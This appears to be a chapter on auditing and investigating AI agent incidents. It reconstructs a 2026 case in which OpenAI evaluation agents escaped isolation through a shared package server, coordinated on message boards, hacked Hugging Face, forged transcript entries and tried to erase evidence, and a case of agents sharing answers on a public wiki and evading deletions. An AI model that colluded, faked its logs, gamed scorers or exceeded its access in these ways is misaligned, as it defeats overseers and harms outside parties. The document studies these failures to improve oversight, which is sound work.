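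If penalties are higher, the evaluator can audit less often. If it audits 5% of attempts, a hidden failure found in an audit must score below −42 to remove the incentive to hide failures. With penalties this large, a mistaken audit could do a lot of damage, and agents might spend too much effort proving their innocence.

Measuring the problem requires auditing far fewer purchases than deterring it does. In case 1, an agent that hides errors looks on average 1.5 points better than it is, and 100 random audits would estimate this gap to within about 0.3 points. Finding such a gap would show the firm that its ratings were misleading, even if it had audited only a small share of purchases. The firm should keep some audits out of training so they remain an independent check. It also has to start recording the private channel, because otherwise even a full audit would miss what agents 4 and 5 said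 there.

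## Reconstructing an incident from incomplete records

Unlike a monitor, an investigator knows that something went wrong and roughly when, and can spend weeks on records that the monitor had to judge in minutes. But these may be the same partial records, minus whatever has been lost since. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation attacked Hugging Face together, and OpenAI and outside investigators reconstructed the events from internal data. In May and June of that year, agents that apparently also belonged to OpenAI swapped answers on a public wiki, and outsiders reconstructed that case from public data alone.

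### What OpenAI saw before the attack

The July attack began in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent ran in its own sandbox without direct internet access. But the sandboxes shared a server that supplied software packages, and agents found they could leave each other notes on it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an agent in a training run posted the first note on May 12, asking for a file that its task required. OpenAI had several signals after that.

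| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access | The report mentions no wider response |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of the overloaded package server | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, and rebuilt the server; tests resumed on July 7 |
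| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal identities | Responders stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI's security tools covered network activity, server failures and the use of credentials. Its chain-of-thought monitoring had concentrated on employees' coding agents rather than research workloads like this one. The company had also switched off its cybersecurity filters to measure what the models could do. Depth was therefore the weakest dimension of the company's view. The security tools could show that an evaluation was scanning the network, but not that hundreds of agents were discussing how to cheat on the evaluation.

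Different people held different parts of the evidence. The responders on June 27 knew about the message board, but according to OpenAI's report, the board's existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

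Rebuilding the server removed the old notes, but agents had a new board running by July 8. They broke into Hugging Face on July 11, and Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. OpenAI's next alert came on July 19, eleven days after the new board started. When OpenAI later ran a replay with monitors on, the monitors raised an alert before the break-in, so the eleven-day delay reflects a gap in coverage more than a lack of evidence.

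### How two companies found that they had the same incident

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI had the agents' records but did not know that they concerned Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

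The alert on July 19 came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and it didn't point to Hugging Face either. While responding, staff preserved files from an outside account where agents had stored material, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of these credentials after its own breach. It had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package server.

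Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others. Agents had found some of their Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, where an unrelated attacker could also have found them. The address of OpenAI's package server is much harder to explain by coincidence, and a storage account that appears in both investigations makes coincidence even less likely. Neither company could have made the connection with confidence from dates alone, because many organisations run agents and many attacks happen every week.

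The discovery also involved some luck. If the agents had stopped on July 13, the alert that led OpenAI to the credentials might never have happened, and OpenAI would have depended on Hugging Face to recognise the server's address.

### Where the main figures come from

OpenAI invited three outside investigators to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between July 30 and August 16. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and was working under contract to METR, according to METR's version of the report.

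An estimated 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

OpenAI also found a clue to which agents joined. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), and many of these were probably impossible. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. An overseer could have used this before the incident by watching agents with unsolved tasks more closely.

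Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the message count because the board was not designed for messages. OpenAI supplied 1.2 million entries, about 87% of which were fragments of files that agents had split to fit the space. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489. A second database they built from the agents' transcripts contained about 110,000 messages, but they consider this an overcount, partly because it includes messages that agents tried and failed to post. The figure of "over 70,000" messages is therefore cautious.

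The figure of 700 comes from a language model that searched the transcripts for signs of taking part. If a classifier has recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, and flags a share $m$ of agents, the true share is

$$p=\frac{m-f}{r-f}.$$

Here $m$ is 700/1,200, or 58%. If the classifier caught 90% of participants and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the true number of participants would be about 750. If it caught 95% and wrongly flagged 15%, the true number would be about 650. Moderate errors would not change the conclusion that hundreds of agents took part.

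### Rebuilding the order of events

An investigator needs the order of events to tell whether one agent copied another or had the same idea independently. The transcripts gave only an approximate start and end time for each agent, and OpenAI said that it couldn't recover the time of every action within the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example in a reply from a website. They spread the steps between two such moments evenly. If an agent saw time $t_1$ and then $t_2$ after $n$ steps, they placed step $k$ at

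$$t=t_1+\frac{k}{n}(t_2-t_1).$$

For example, if an agent took 60 steps between 10:00 and 10:30, the method would place step 20 at 10:10. If the first step was a 15-minute download and the other steps shared the remaining time equally, the correct time would be about 10:20.

The method was tested by hiding known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so this test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without any. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes.

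The reconstructed timeline is accurate enough to show that the attack spread within hours, but not always to show which agent acted first. At least three agents seem to have successfully altered their own records before the agent whose technique later spread. Wijk and colleagues suggest that others may not have copied these earlier agents because their technique was poorly publicized, or that the timestamps may be wrong and these agents did not act earlier.

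### How much was missing

The first transcripts that OpenAI shared were a poor basis for conclusions because OpenAI had chosen them, about 285 in all, by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those (20%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 45%). OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30%.

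On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had selected with a simple search for the board's location, bringing the total to about 1,300. Wijk and colleagues drew another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them. They linked six more to an agent in the collection without finding the action, and could do neither for the remaining one.

They conclude that agents in the collection wrote well over 95% of the messages. The sample's best estimate, 99 out of 100, supports this, but its 95% interval starts just below 95%. The transcripts contain an estimated 93% of the activity (93 out of 100), with an interval of about 86% to 97%.

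Tracing messages back to transcripts is a good test because it compares two records made in different ways. It only measures what is missing from the transcripts, though, because conversations that took place entirely off the main board couldn't be sampled. Agents also communicated elsewhere on the package server and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication on the server, a figure the investigators consider plausible but did not check carefully.

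Some sandboxes had reset to an earlier state, which erased the agent's recent transcript. These resets came in waves, so the gaps weren't random, and several agents' accounts of the same hour could be lost together. Some agents also tried to cause resets, in one case to erase incriminating evidence, but the investigators found no sign that any of them succeeded.

### How much one agent coordinated

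An agent with an unusually large budget handed out hundreds of assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. To estimate its reach, Wijk and colleagues traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents. Nine had at some point received an assignment that originated with this coordinator.

Nine out of 30 is 30%, but the sample is small. For a share $\hat p$ in a sample of $n$, the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, is

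$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The result is about 17% to 48%. If the sample represents all 1,200 agents, the coordinator's assignments reached somewhere between 200 and 575 of them. Halving the width of the interval would take about 120 traced agents.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the tracing missed a link in a chain of assignments, the true share is higher. An agent that received an assignment may also not have carried it out, or might have done the same thing without it. The coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active and was not one of the main organisers of the attack on Hugging Face, so removing it would probably not have prevented the attack.

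### Investigating with the help of AI

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search them for particular kinds of behaviour and summarise what it found. OpenAI provided the computing credits for this work, worth about $400,000. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it.

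They found it unreliable and often credulous. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For instance, one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

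GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to protect other agents, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. A model from another developer would have been less likely to share its habits. Running two different models on the same sample would have shown how often they disagreed.

Doubts about the analysis matter most for conclusions about the agents' motives. OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. Their evidence is a classification of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were tagged as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, with the scorer tagged as the main motive for about 60%. Most agents apparently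 had both motives, and the investigators had no time to check the tags in detail, so the disagreement between the reports is unresolved.

Some conclusions also rest on few transcripts. The investigators saw no agent decide that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task, but they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. If they checked 30, the true rate could still be almost 10%, and if they checked 10, it could be 26%.

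### Records that the agents had altered

Agents had deliberately put false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. They believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to check whether they had solved the task as intended, so they had a reason to make their work look better. OpenAI had set up no such check. The agents found ways to make a transcript show one command and its result while a different command ran, and they shared the technique on the board.

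Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts with such entries. All the entries they found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed one word but appeared to print another. The 7% is a minimum because their search missed some cases they knew about from other work.

Finding only obvious alterations is weak evidence that there were no subtle ones. If the search had a 5% chance of noticing each subtly altered transcript, and the collection contained 58 of them, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none. The investigators argue more convincingly that agents had to prepare the deception in steps that the transcript recorded. They also expected to see some attempts of intermediate skill if any agent had managed to hide its deception completely, and they saw none.

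The two reports seem to conflict. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, while Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different record from those transcripts, or if OpenAI was describing other attempts. Until OpenAI explains the difference, an overseer should assume that this technique can affect a log the overseer relies on.

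The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on July 20, a day after agents had obtained extensive control of the system that ran the server. The investigators saw that agents had earlier tried and failed to delete or edit messages, but they had no transcripts from July 19. They consider significant changes to the board unlikely because the agents had little reason to make them.

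### Agents on a public wiki

The outsiders who published collusion.wiki had no access to OpenAI, but they found about 18,000 posts by AI agents. Most were on a 25-year-old German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade, so there was little human activity to mistake for the agents'. Agents made around 13,000 edits in the week starting June 16.

The researchers worked out from the posts that the agents had a timed task of looking up facts on the web, usually in five rounds. The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it, but they found a way to write anyway. Because many of them had the same questions, they posted answers for each other and tried to find out what the next questions would be.

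The researchers had to infer who ran the agents, and their evidence varies in strength. Many agents called themselves OpenAI researchers, but anyone can choose such a name. Of the roughly 17,000 edits on the main wiki, 98.5% came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI and many other companies use. If, to use invented figures, OpenAI had a 90% chance of running its agents on Azure and another operator had a 25% chance, the Azure addresses would multiply the odds in favour of OpenAI by 3.6. The edits count as one piece of evidence in this calculation because an operator chooses a cloud service for the whole project, not for each edit.

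Other evidence points more strongly to OpenAI's involvement. An address that OpenAI lists for its page-reading tool usually visited a page within minutes of an edit to it. From June 21, addresses registered to OpenAI also visited the wiki in a pattern that looked like people browsing. The agents, which had posted on 26 of the previous 30 days, stopped on June 22 and returned only on July 1 and 2. The researchers infer that OpenAI discovered the activity and intervened. The record fits that explanation well, but it would look the same if a test had happened to end that week.

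Which records survived depended on each site's retention rules. The main wiki kept old versions only for edits of more than 64 characters, and another site only for edits of more than 100. When an administrator deleted the agents' pages, the researchers could restore most of them from these versions, but a few were lost. Rules like these discard short messages, so a one-word answer or a brief agreement might be missing even where a table of data would survive. Agents also adapted to the deletions. One noticed that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and saved a backup under a name beginning with ZZZ.

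### What each group could conclude

| Question | The July attack, from OpenAI's records | The wiki, from public records |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote a message? | Traceable to an exact action for 93 of 100 sampled messages | Only a self-chosen name and a network address |
| When? | Estimated, usually to within minutes | Recorded by the website |
| What was the task? | Known | Inferred from posts; training or testing unclear |
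| Why did the agents do it? | Chain of thought, read mostly by a language model | Only what agents told each other |
| Can others check the findings? | Only through OpenAI | Yes, the data is public |

The outsiders had the better record of time, but without transcripts they could not be sure how many agents there were. They counted over 3,700 names on the wiki, though one agent may have used several. Wijk and colleagues were also unsure at first whether each name on their message board belonged to one agent, and could settle the question only after they had nearly all the transcripts.

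Chain of thought also affected conclusions about intent. A message that offers help with cheating looks the same whether its author wants to help others or expects something in return. In the July transcripts, agents often reasoned that sharing a discovery would help their peers and not themselves. The wiki researchers could establish that agents shared answers, but they acknowledge that the agents' reasoning would probably provide much more evidence about motives.

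### Who decided what the investigators could see

OpenAI set the dates of the July investigation, June 26 to July 13, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover the message boards in training since May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards or the quality of its response. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version.

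A critic could fairly object that a company should not set the limits of an investigation into itself. The dates it covered excluded most of the activity on the wiki, which might have shown whether the July attack was part of a wider pattern, and that question was also outside the agreed scope. According to collusion.wiki, neither final report explicitly mentions the wiki.

Wijk and colleagues reply that they took no payment apart from the computing credits, and that OpenAI answered questions openly and provided more data when asked. They also say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They acknowledge a conflict of interest, because METR depends on good relations with AI companies. The investigators also worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. These concerns influenced some drafting and editing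 decisions, but the investigators stand by their substantive claims.

The admission makes them more credible, and much of what they published is unflattering to OpenAI. Their account still supports the critic on access. OpenAI had originally planned one visit, and they discovered the altered transcripts only on the third. If OpenAI had not invited them back, the report would have relied on a collection containing less than a third of the relevant activity. An agreement made before any incident, with a right to return and to draw random samples from all the records, would remove that dependence on the company's goodwill.

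### Records that would have helped

Much of the investigators' work went into reconstructing information that OpenAI could easily have recorded at the time. Many sandboxes had used the same credential for the package server, so investigators could not use it to tell which agent had acted. If each agent had had its own credential, and the server had logged it with every request, they could have found the author of a message by looking up one entry instead of searching 1,300 transcripts.

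To expose false entries, an overseer needs a second record that the agents can't write to. The software that passes on an agent's commands could log each one outside the sandbox, and the machine that executes it could send its own log to write-once storage. If the two disagree, someone has altered a record or a log is faulty. Network records would also help, since an agent that secretly contacts an outside service still produces traffic. OpenAI could also have copied the message board every day, which would have revealed whether any copied message was later deleted.

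Logs must be kept for longer than harm takes to surface. OpenAI's timeline begins on April 20, when an agent first wrote a file to the package server, and the alert came 90 days later, on July 19. If logs had been kept for only 30 days, the investigators would have lost the evidence of how the first message board began. Records of all lengths should also be kept for the same period, so that nobody has to guess which kinds of message are missing.

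For the firm that bought its computers from supplier B, the most useful record is each agent's full transcript, including everything the agent read. Each private message between agents 4 and 5 then exists in both the sender's and the receiver's transcripts, even though the firm never logged the channel. If each transcript has lost a random 10% of its contents, only 1% of the messages are missing from both. A crash that erases both agents' work at once would destroy both copies, so the firm should store the transcripts separately as the agents write them. The firm should also keep the transcripts at least until the warranty ends, since it may not discover before then that B never offered a five-year warranty.
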